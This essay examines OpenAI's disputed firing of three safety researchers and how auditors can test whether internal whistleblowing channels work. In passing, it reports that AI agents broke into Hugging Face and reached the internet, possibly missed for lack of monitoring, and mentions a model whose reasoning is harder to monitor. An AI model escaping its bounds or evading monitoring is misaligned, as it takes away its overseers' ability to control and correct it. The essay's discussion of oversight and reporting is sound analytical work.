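On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's own investigation. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 8, the three published a letter to the company's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee,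 and gave their own accounts on social media.

| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
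| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting; she had asked for its removal, and she reported an accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI's account is much less specific. The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, with a number of violations that it didn't disclose. It told ABC News (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator.

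Both accounts could be incomplete. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety gave him the reason in a meeting and that he received nothing in writing. If he remembers the meeting correctly, OpenAI's public statements leave out that reason, and if OpenAI is right about repeated violations, his account leaves out some of them. The three also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about Astra, a model whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor. They wrote that they had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

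Someone with access could check much of this fairly quickly. IT records should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed, and the executive should have her message about the click. Balesni's managers know what he told them. METR has its own copies of whatever Korbak wrote to it, though it declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect its former employees' privacy, but this reason is weaker now that all three have published their accounts and Balesni has invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

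### When talking to outsiders is the job

Most companies can tell staff not to discuss confidential matters with outsiders, but a company under investigation by an outside evaluator needs some of its staff to do so. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the break-in, and people who understood the records had to explain them.

Suppose METR asks why a log has a gap. The true answer may be that staff were moving the agents to an unreleased model that week. An engineer who says so reveals a confidential fact, but leaving it out may mislead the investigation. OpenAI's agreement with METR may cover what METR can publish but not what the engineer can say on a call. The engineer could ask a lawyer about every question, but an eleven-week assessment could involve hundreds of questions.

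Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Under those conditions, staff tend to rely on what their managers seem to accept. OpenAI calls the policies that the three broke "clear". Both descriptions may be accurate if a written rule about sensitive information was clear but people working with evaluators routinely broke it with their managers' knowledge. The employee would then have broken the rule but still have good reason to feel unfairly treated.

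Balesni's work was even harder to fit into ordinary rules. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, so he had extensive contact with people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and top executives as he did it, and understood that senior people supported it. The risk to OpenAI was also greater than in Korbak's case, since a careless remark could reveal to a competitor how the company trains its models. An executive could support the aim of such talks without having approved each document, and it is unclear from Balesni's account whether anyone had.

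Wang's case, as she describes it, has little to do with evaluators. OpenAI could have been justified in dismissing one of the three and wrong to dismiss another, though grouping them together makes the story simpler for both sides.

Koch and his co-authors charge that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. This goes too far, because a company's promise of access doesn't allow every employee to decide what to hand over. Companies would also probably let fewer evaluators in if working with them made staff impossible to dismiss. But a company that makes such a promise should tell its staff how to carry it out. It could give each employee who works with evaluators a short written list of what they may share freely, what needs approval and from whom, and what they must never share. If the employee followed the list, the company couldn't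 later call that sharing misconduct.

NPR reports that an unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, one of which was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the existing policies were clear, unless the violations concerned something else.

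### What happened next

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that people outside the AI labs currently hear about a safety incident only if the lab involved chooses to disclose it. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did. But to learn about events inside OpenAI, outsiders depended on the company and on evaluators, who in turn depended on people like Korbak.

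In their first interview, with Roose and Newton on October 23, Korbak and Balesni repeated their claim that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests (2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). At the end of the month, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman a nonbinding letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on model development in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

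The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or greatly reduce evaluators' access. The first fear hasn't come true, since METR was among the four organisations OpenAI signed up in November. The second looks more justified, because Apollo was given narrow access and a list of approved interviewees. Nobody has shown that the dismissals caused these limits. OpenAI may have wanted them anyway, and the list at least makes it clearer who may talk.

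### Leaving in order to speak

Some staff resign before they speak publicly. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reports that the break-in at Hugging Face contributed to the resignation, which drew lawmakers' attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared some of the worry, though he was not replying for the company. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk.

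By early October, David Robinson had also resigned from OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, the documents outsiders rely on most. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, an October 2026 article in Digital Market Reports.

A resignation shows that someone felt strongly enough to give up a well-paid job. It is much weaker evidence about the reporting channel, because a person may leave after the channel failed them or without trying it. "Broken" is also too vague to check. An auditor could learn more by asking Robinson which findings a report left out, who decided to omit them, and when. OpenAI could help by releasing former staff from confidentiality for such interviews. Otherwise the auditor will mostly hear from people who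 still depend on the company for their pay.

### Did raising a concern inside a company change anything?

Of these cases, the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* came closest to success. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, called for slower development of the most advanced models so that safety work could catch up. The letter from Korbak and colleagues credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which OpenAI later used in the title of its account of that summer's pauses in training. The staff may have influenced the company, but the break-in had just given OpenAI an obvious reason to slow down regardless of the petition.

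The petition also differed from a report through an internal channel because hundreds of people signed it, so no single employee had to take the whole risk, and because the public could see it. Showing that such a channel works would require a case in which one person reported a specific problem, somebody investigated, and the company fixed it before outsiders were involved.

Wang says she made such a report about a much smaller problem when she told IT that she still had access to an executive's inbox, and that IT didn't remove her access. If that's right, OpenAI dismissed her over a risk she had already asked the company to remove.

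OpenAI executives reportedly ignored the emailed warning about monitoring, which seems to have been a more serious failure. Better monitoring might have caught the agents before they broke into Hugging Face, though the public record doesn't show whether the employees had asked for the measures that would have helped.

### Why the public cases can't give a success rate

Two hypothetical companies each receive 100 internal reports a year. The first fixes 95 of the problems, and one of the five people it disappoints goes to a newspaper. The second fixes 20, but the other 80 people are so afraid of losing their jobs that only one of them goes to a newspaper. Newspaper readers see one failure at each company, so they can't tell that the first company's channel works far better.

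Successful reports usually stay private for good reasons. The company doesn't want to advertise a dangerous mistake, and the person who reported it may not want colleagues to know. In one journalist's experience, almost every whistleblower had first tried an official channel. That experience also tends to miss successful reports, because people whose employers listened had little reason to contact a journalist.

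Public cases can also make companies look better than they are, because they leave out people who gave up after their manager dismissed a concern and people who accepted money to leave quietly. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit contract could stop departing staff from disclosing both their complaint and the contract itself. A lack of public cases may therefore mean that a company's managers handle concerns well or that its legal agreements keep complaints from becoming public.

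The cases can still show how a channel fails. One example is enough to show that a company can write a contract that makes people afraid to speak, or dismiss an evaluator's main contact without publicly saying which rule he broke. An auditor can then look for the same weaknesses at other companies without knowing how common they are.

### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Three dismissals at a company with thousands of employees shouldn't much change the average employee's estimate of their own risk. But very few people at OpenAI worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and the person at the centre of that work lost his job. The next employee OpenAI asks to do similar work will reasonably give more weight to his case than to the average risk across the company.

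Being wrong can also cost an employee a lot of money. According to Transformer, OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and those dismissed could lose large future payouts. Suppose an engineer expects to receive $2 million in shares over the next few years. If she thinks a report carries a 0.5% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $10,000. If a colleague's dismissal raises her estimate to 5%, it rises to $100,000. She bears this loss herself, while most of the benefit of a safer model goes to other people.

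Employees judge the risk of raising a concern by what they believe happened to others, so even a fair dismissal can silence people. OpenAI may have had excellent reasons for dismissing Korbak. If other staff don't know those reasons, they can't tell which of his actions to avoid, and the safest course is to avoid anything that resembles what he did. Korbak and colleagues write that staff are "left guessing where the line is". By contrast, a clearly explained dismissal for selling secrets would deter hardly anyone from reporting a missing safety test.

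The three researchers, who have a stake in the dispute, say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. But the research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." That assurance would be easier to believe if someone independent had examined the cases. The Safety and Security Committee could ask an outside lawyer to read the evidence, hear from all three researchers and tell staff which rules, if any, each of them had broken. If the lawyer found that OpenAI had been right, the company would have a credible defence, and its employees would know what they can still safely tell METR.

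## How can one tell whether a reporting channel works?

A company that receives no safety reports may have no serious problems, or its staff may have decided that reporting is too risky. Managers can't easily tell which, and outsiders seldom know how many reports there were. Most of the usual measures of a reporting channel are similarly ambiguous.

### The usual measures

The largest recent dataset, in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems and runs the anonymous line that Anthropic's staff use. The organisations in its dataset employ about 77 million people, many in shops, hospitals and banks, so the figures are only a rough comparison for AI companies. Most of the benchmarks describe the median organisation.

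| Measure | Benchmark for 2025 | How a good-looking figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | Staff may report rude colleagues but not dangerous models |
| Anonymous share | 55% | A low share may mean that staff trust the company, or that frightened people have stopped reporting |
| Substantiation rate | 44% | Staff may report only what they can already prove |
| Time to close a case | 28 days | Investigators may close difficult cases too early |
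| Retaliation complaints | 1.2% of all reports | People whose managers punished them for one report may not risk another |
| Staff awareness and trust | None from NAVEX | People who distrust the company may not answer its survey honestly |

The number of reports depends heavily on which sources a company counts. Organisations that logged concerns from every source, including emails and conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that counted only their web form and telephone line. Nearly half of all reports concerned workplace conduct, such as harassment and incivility. An AI company with 5,000 staff and the overall median rate would receive about 82 reports a year, and possibly none would be about a model.

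Small AI companies can't use the benchmark, because NAVEX leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports. A company of 200 people would appear in the data only if it received at least five reports per 100 employees, three times the overall median.

The anonymous share also varies by route. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports. A company that replaces its telephone line with a web form may therefore see more anonymous reports even if its staff trust it as much as before. The share of anonymous reporters who return to the system after filing a report is a more useful measure. The median was 31%, so most of them would never have seen an investigator's question.

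A company can also raise its substantiation rate without investigating any better, because the usual formula leaves out cases that investigators close for lack of information. Suppose investigators receive 100 reports, confirm 22, reject 28 and close 50 for lack of information. The substantiation rate is 22 out of 50, or 44%, although they confirmed only 22% of all reports.

Investigators confirmed half of the named reports at the median organisation, but only about a third of the anonymous ones. Anonymous reports may be less accurate, or investigators may put less effort into them. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment that supports the second explanation. Researchers gave 83 experienced members of company audit committees an allegation of financial wrongdoing by top executives, and asked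 how credible it was and what resources they would commit to investigating it. They found that committee members can fail to investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently. A company that neglects such reports will confirm few of them, and may then treat the low rate as a reason to keep neglecting them.

The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. Depending on the category, organisations closed between 15% and 25% of cases within a day, but NAVEX warns that some of these were still open in another department. For a safety report, the closing date matters less than how soon someone reduces the danger. If 40 people are using an untested model, it is better to suspend their access on the first day and close the case after two months than to do nothing and close it after two weeks.

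Investigators confirmed 16% of retaliation complaints, by far the lowest rate among the common categories. Some complaints are surely mistaken, but retaliation is also hard to prove.

Companies can ask staff whether they know about the channel and trust it. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for at least 70% of staff to agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But an average can hide distrust among the people whose answers matter most. If 95% of 1,900 ordinary employees agree and only 30% of 100 safety researchers do, the company can still report 92% agreement.

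Companies can ask employees about their reporting channels, but many don't. ASIC (2025), the Australian companies regulator, found that 58% of the companies it reviewed hadn't sought employees' feedback on whistleblowing or the culture of speaking up in the previous year. In *AI Companies*, AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, reports that a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed didn't know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group may be unusually worried, so these answers don't show how common such fears are.

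### When silence is a warning

According to NAVEX Global (2018), many executive teams had a "goal" of receiving no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling its staff about the channel. Whether a company should worry about receiving none depends largely on how many reports it should expect.

The numbers in this example are assumed. In a company of 5,000 people, suppose that 1% see a serious problem in a given year and 30% of those report it:

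5,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 15 reports

A Poisson model, a standard way to estimate how often independent events occur, gives the chance of zero reports when 15 are expected as e^−15, or about one in three million. If the company receives none, its staff either see far fewer serious problems than assumed or aren't using the channel.

Now suppose that a safety team has 200 people. They work closer to the danger, so 2% see a serious problem, but they are also easier to identify, so only 20% of those report it:

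200 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.8 reports

The chance of a year with no reports is now e^−0.8, or about 45%. If the team were too frightened ever to use the channel, that chance would be 100%. A silent year is therefore only about twice as likely with a useless channel as with this one, so it is weak evidence that the channel is useless. Under these assumptions, the chance of unbroken silence would take four years to fall below 5%, and by then the company would have replaced its models several times.

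The model also assumes that people decide independently. But the 50 witnesses in the larger company might all have seen the same two problems, and a manager might have assured everyone that somebody was dealing with them. The probability of zero reports would then be much higher than one in three million, though the silence would still be a good reason to ask the witnesses what happened.

### Do companies with more reports stay out of trouble?

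In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American listed companies. NAVEX supplied the data without names or the text of the reports. The researchers measured how actively each company used its system, including how many reports it received, how much information they contained and how often managers reviewed them, and compared this with the company's record of lawsuits and government fines. Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and fines, and paid less for them.

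The researchers summarized an earlier version of the study, covering just over 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The summary compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, which is roughly the typical difference between companies. Companies that used it more had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. The researchers found no evidence that more active use was associated with more whistleblowing to regulators.

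These results are evidence against a common fear among managers that many reports mean a company is badly run. If companies received more reports mainly because they had more problems, they should also have faced more lawsuits. ASIC's Australian review provides further evidence, since companies with more mature whistleblowing practices generally received more reports.

But the study doesn't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less. Good managers might both encourage staff to speak up and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. All the companies already had a reporting system, so the comparison can't show what happens when a company introduces one. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because managers who hear about a problem early may prevent a lawsuit either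 by fixing the problem or by quietly paying the victim.

Welch and Stubben (2020) found in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that second-hand reports were more likely than first-hand ones to contain information that helped companies avoid lawsuits and fines. Their explanation is that people report their own minor grievances first-hand, such as a broken thermostat, but often learn about serious misconduct through others. Reports with few details were also useful, because some people wanted to find someone they could trust before they said more. An AI company that dismissed a vague or second-hand safety report might therefore miss a serious problem.

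A company could test cause and effect more directly by reminding staff about the channel at a randomly chosen half of its offices, then checking whether those offices discovered problems sooner than the others. Nothing in the study suggests how well a channel would prevent a rare catastrophe, which may not appear in the data until it has already happened.

### What AI companies have disclosed

AIWI and the Future of Life Institute have assessed AI companies' reporting systems from outside. AIWI grades only how much a company discloses about its system. At Level 0, the company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, outsiders can read the policy and see how it works. Level 2 requires evidence of results, such as how many reports the company received, how satisfied the people who made them were, and what share of those people later left the company. All six companies in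 AIWI's comparison reached Level 0, but only OpenAI reached Level 1 and none reached Level 2.

Level 2 isn't an unusual demand. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

The Future of Life Institute scores the quality of each company's reporting system in its AI Safety Index. The index has 29 items on whistleblowing policies, drawn partly from international standards and the EU directive. Institute staff score each item from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

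| Company | What it had disclosed by June 2026 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct; more details in the questionnaire | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Public policy on raising concerns | 5.4 |
| Meta | Public code and harassment policy; a whistleblower policy that only covered people can read | 4.7 |
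| xAI | A statement that staff may alert government agencies; earlier questionnaire answers | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that forbids retaliation | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing found; it skipped these questions | 0.0 |

(AIWI marks Anthropic as below Level 1, whereas the institute counts its policy as public.)

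The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. Google's score depends largely on answers that outsiders can't compare with a published policy. The institute also gives 0 when it has no information, so a zero doesn't prove that a protection is missing. For example, OpenAI got 0 for two-way anonymous messaging, although its Integrity Line allows it.

The items on which all nine companies scored 0 are more informative: measuring how well their system works, having an outsider certify it, and watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. Only Google got any points for letting people appeal. Meta told the institute that it was developing a protocol for reports about AI risks, under which all reports would eventually reach its chief AI officer, among others, which is a problem if a report is about that officer.

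A good policy is not evidence that a company treats people well. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but it also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, after she wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and each breach could cost her $50,000. Alibaba's code forbids retaliation too. In 2021, one of its employees publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager and, a few months later, the employee, whom it accused of spreading false information.

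The institute looks for whistleblower disputes but found no public record of any at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. That absence is as ambiguous as a year without internal reports. OpenAI's disputed dismissals of October 2026 came after the institute had finished collecting evidence, and neither assessment could have predicted them from the company's policy.

### Sending test reports

An auditor with access to a company can learn much more, starting with whether anyone answers the reporting line. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent each of nearly 250 large American companies four questions about possible misconduct, covering false accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. About 10% didn't respond in time. Most companies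 did better, but at the others an employee with an urgent warning might not have reached anyone.

A reply doesn't mean that anyone will investigate. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the study, quotes a manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated the usable ones. More than seven calls over two years pointed to a single theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

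To avoid causing harm, Soltes wrote his test reports as hypothetical questions, with words such as "suppose", so that companies wouldn't begin expensive investigations. He also kept the companies' names secret. With the board's permission, an auditor could send a more realistic report, such as one saying that an invented test server has no monitoring. The report shouldn't name a real employee, and one independent director should know about the exercise and be able to stop it. Another test report could mention an unnamed top executive, to see whether it reaches the board without passing through management.

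Such tests can't reveal retaliation, because there is no real reporter for a manager to punish.

### Following real cases

An auditor can see what happens to genuine reports by tracing closed cases from the first message to the repair. At a large company, the auditor can take a random sample, but should also read every serious safety report and every report about senior people. For each case, the auditor should check whether the investigator looked at the logs before closing it, whether the company fixed the problem, and whether the fix still works. The auditor should look most closely at cases the company called unsubstantiated, since a poor investigation usually ends that way. If an outside firm runs the reporting line, the auditor can also compare the firm's list of reports with the company's to see whether any have disappeared.

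Case files don't include people who decided not to report, so the auditor has to interview staff in confidence. The auditor should choose most interviewees at random, let others volunteer privately, and include former employees. It should ask interviewees what they have seen, whom they told, and what they think would happen to someone who reported it. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo, in which the company approves interviewees in advance, wouldn't be suitable for this.

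The auditor can also check what happened to reporters afterwards by comparing their pay, performance ratings, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. Suppose 6 of 20 reporters left within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. At that rate, 2 departures would be expected, and the chance of 6 or more would be about 1%. This would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who report problems may already be unhappy with their manager or planning to leave. Their performance ratings from before the report would help to separate these explanations. The comparison can't include anonymous reporters, and a company with three reporters has too few for statistics.

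An auditor may learn the most by starting from incidents that the company discovered in some other way, such as through its logs or from a customer. The auditor asks who had noticed each problem beforehand and whether they reported it. If staff had noticed 12 incidents and reported 3 of them, the reporting rate is 25%. The auditor can use this figure in place of the assumed 20% or 30% in the calculation about silence. It is only an estimate because it leaves out problems that nobody ever discovered. At OpenAI, an auditor could ask the team that saw agents reach the internet in late May whether anyone thought of using the reporting channel, and if not, why not.

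### Keeping reporters hidden from their managers

All these checks could expose the people they are supposed to protect. If an auditor asks for one engineer's personnel file a month after an anonymous report, her manager will probably guess that she made the report.

As in an investigation, the auditor should request the same records for a large group so that the request doesn't reveal who reported a concern. An outside firm can hold the list of known reporters, match it with the personnel data and give the auditor the results without names. The company never sees the matched list. To protect reporters' identities in interviews, the auditor should also interview many people who haven't reported anything, ask everyone the same questions, and meet them where their managers can't see who comes and goes. The auditor can read the original case files in a secure room and leave identifying details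 out of any notes the company will see.

Even published statistics can reveal who made a report. In the safety team of 200, an entry such as "one report, substantiated, about monitoring" might be enough for colleagues to recognise the case and the person who reported it. The auditor could publish three-year totals or combine several companies' figures, and give the details only to independent directors who need them to fix the problem.
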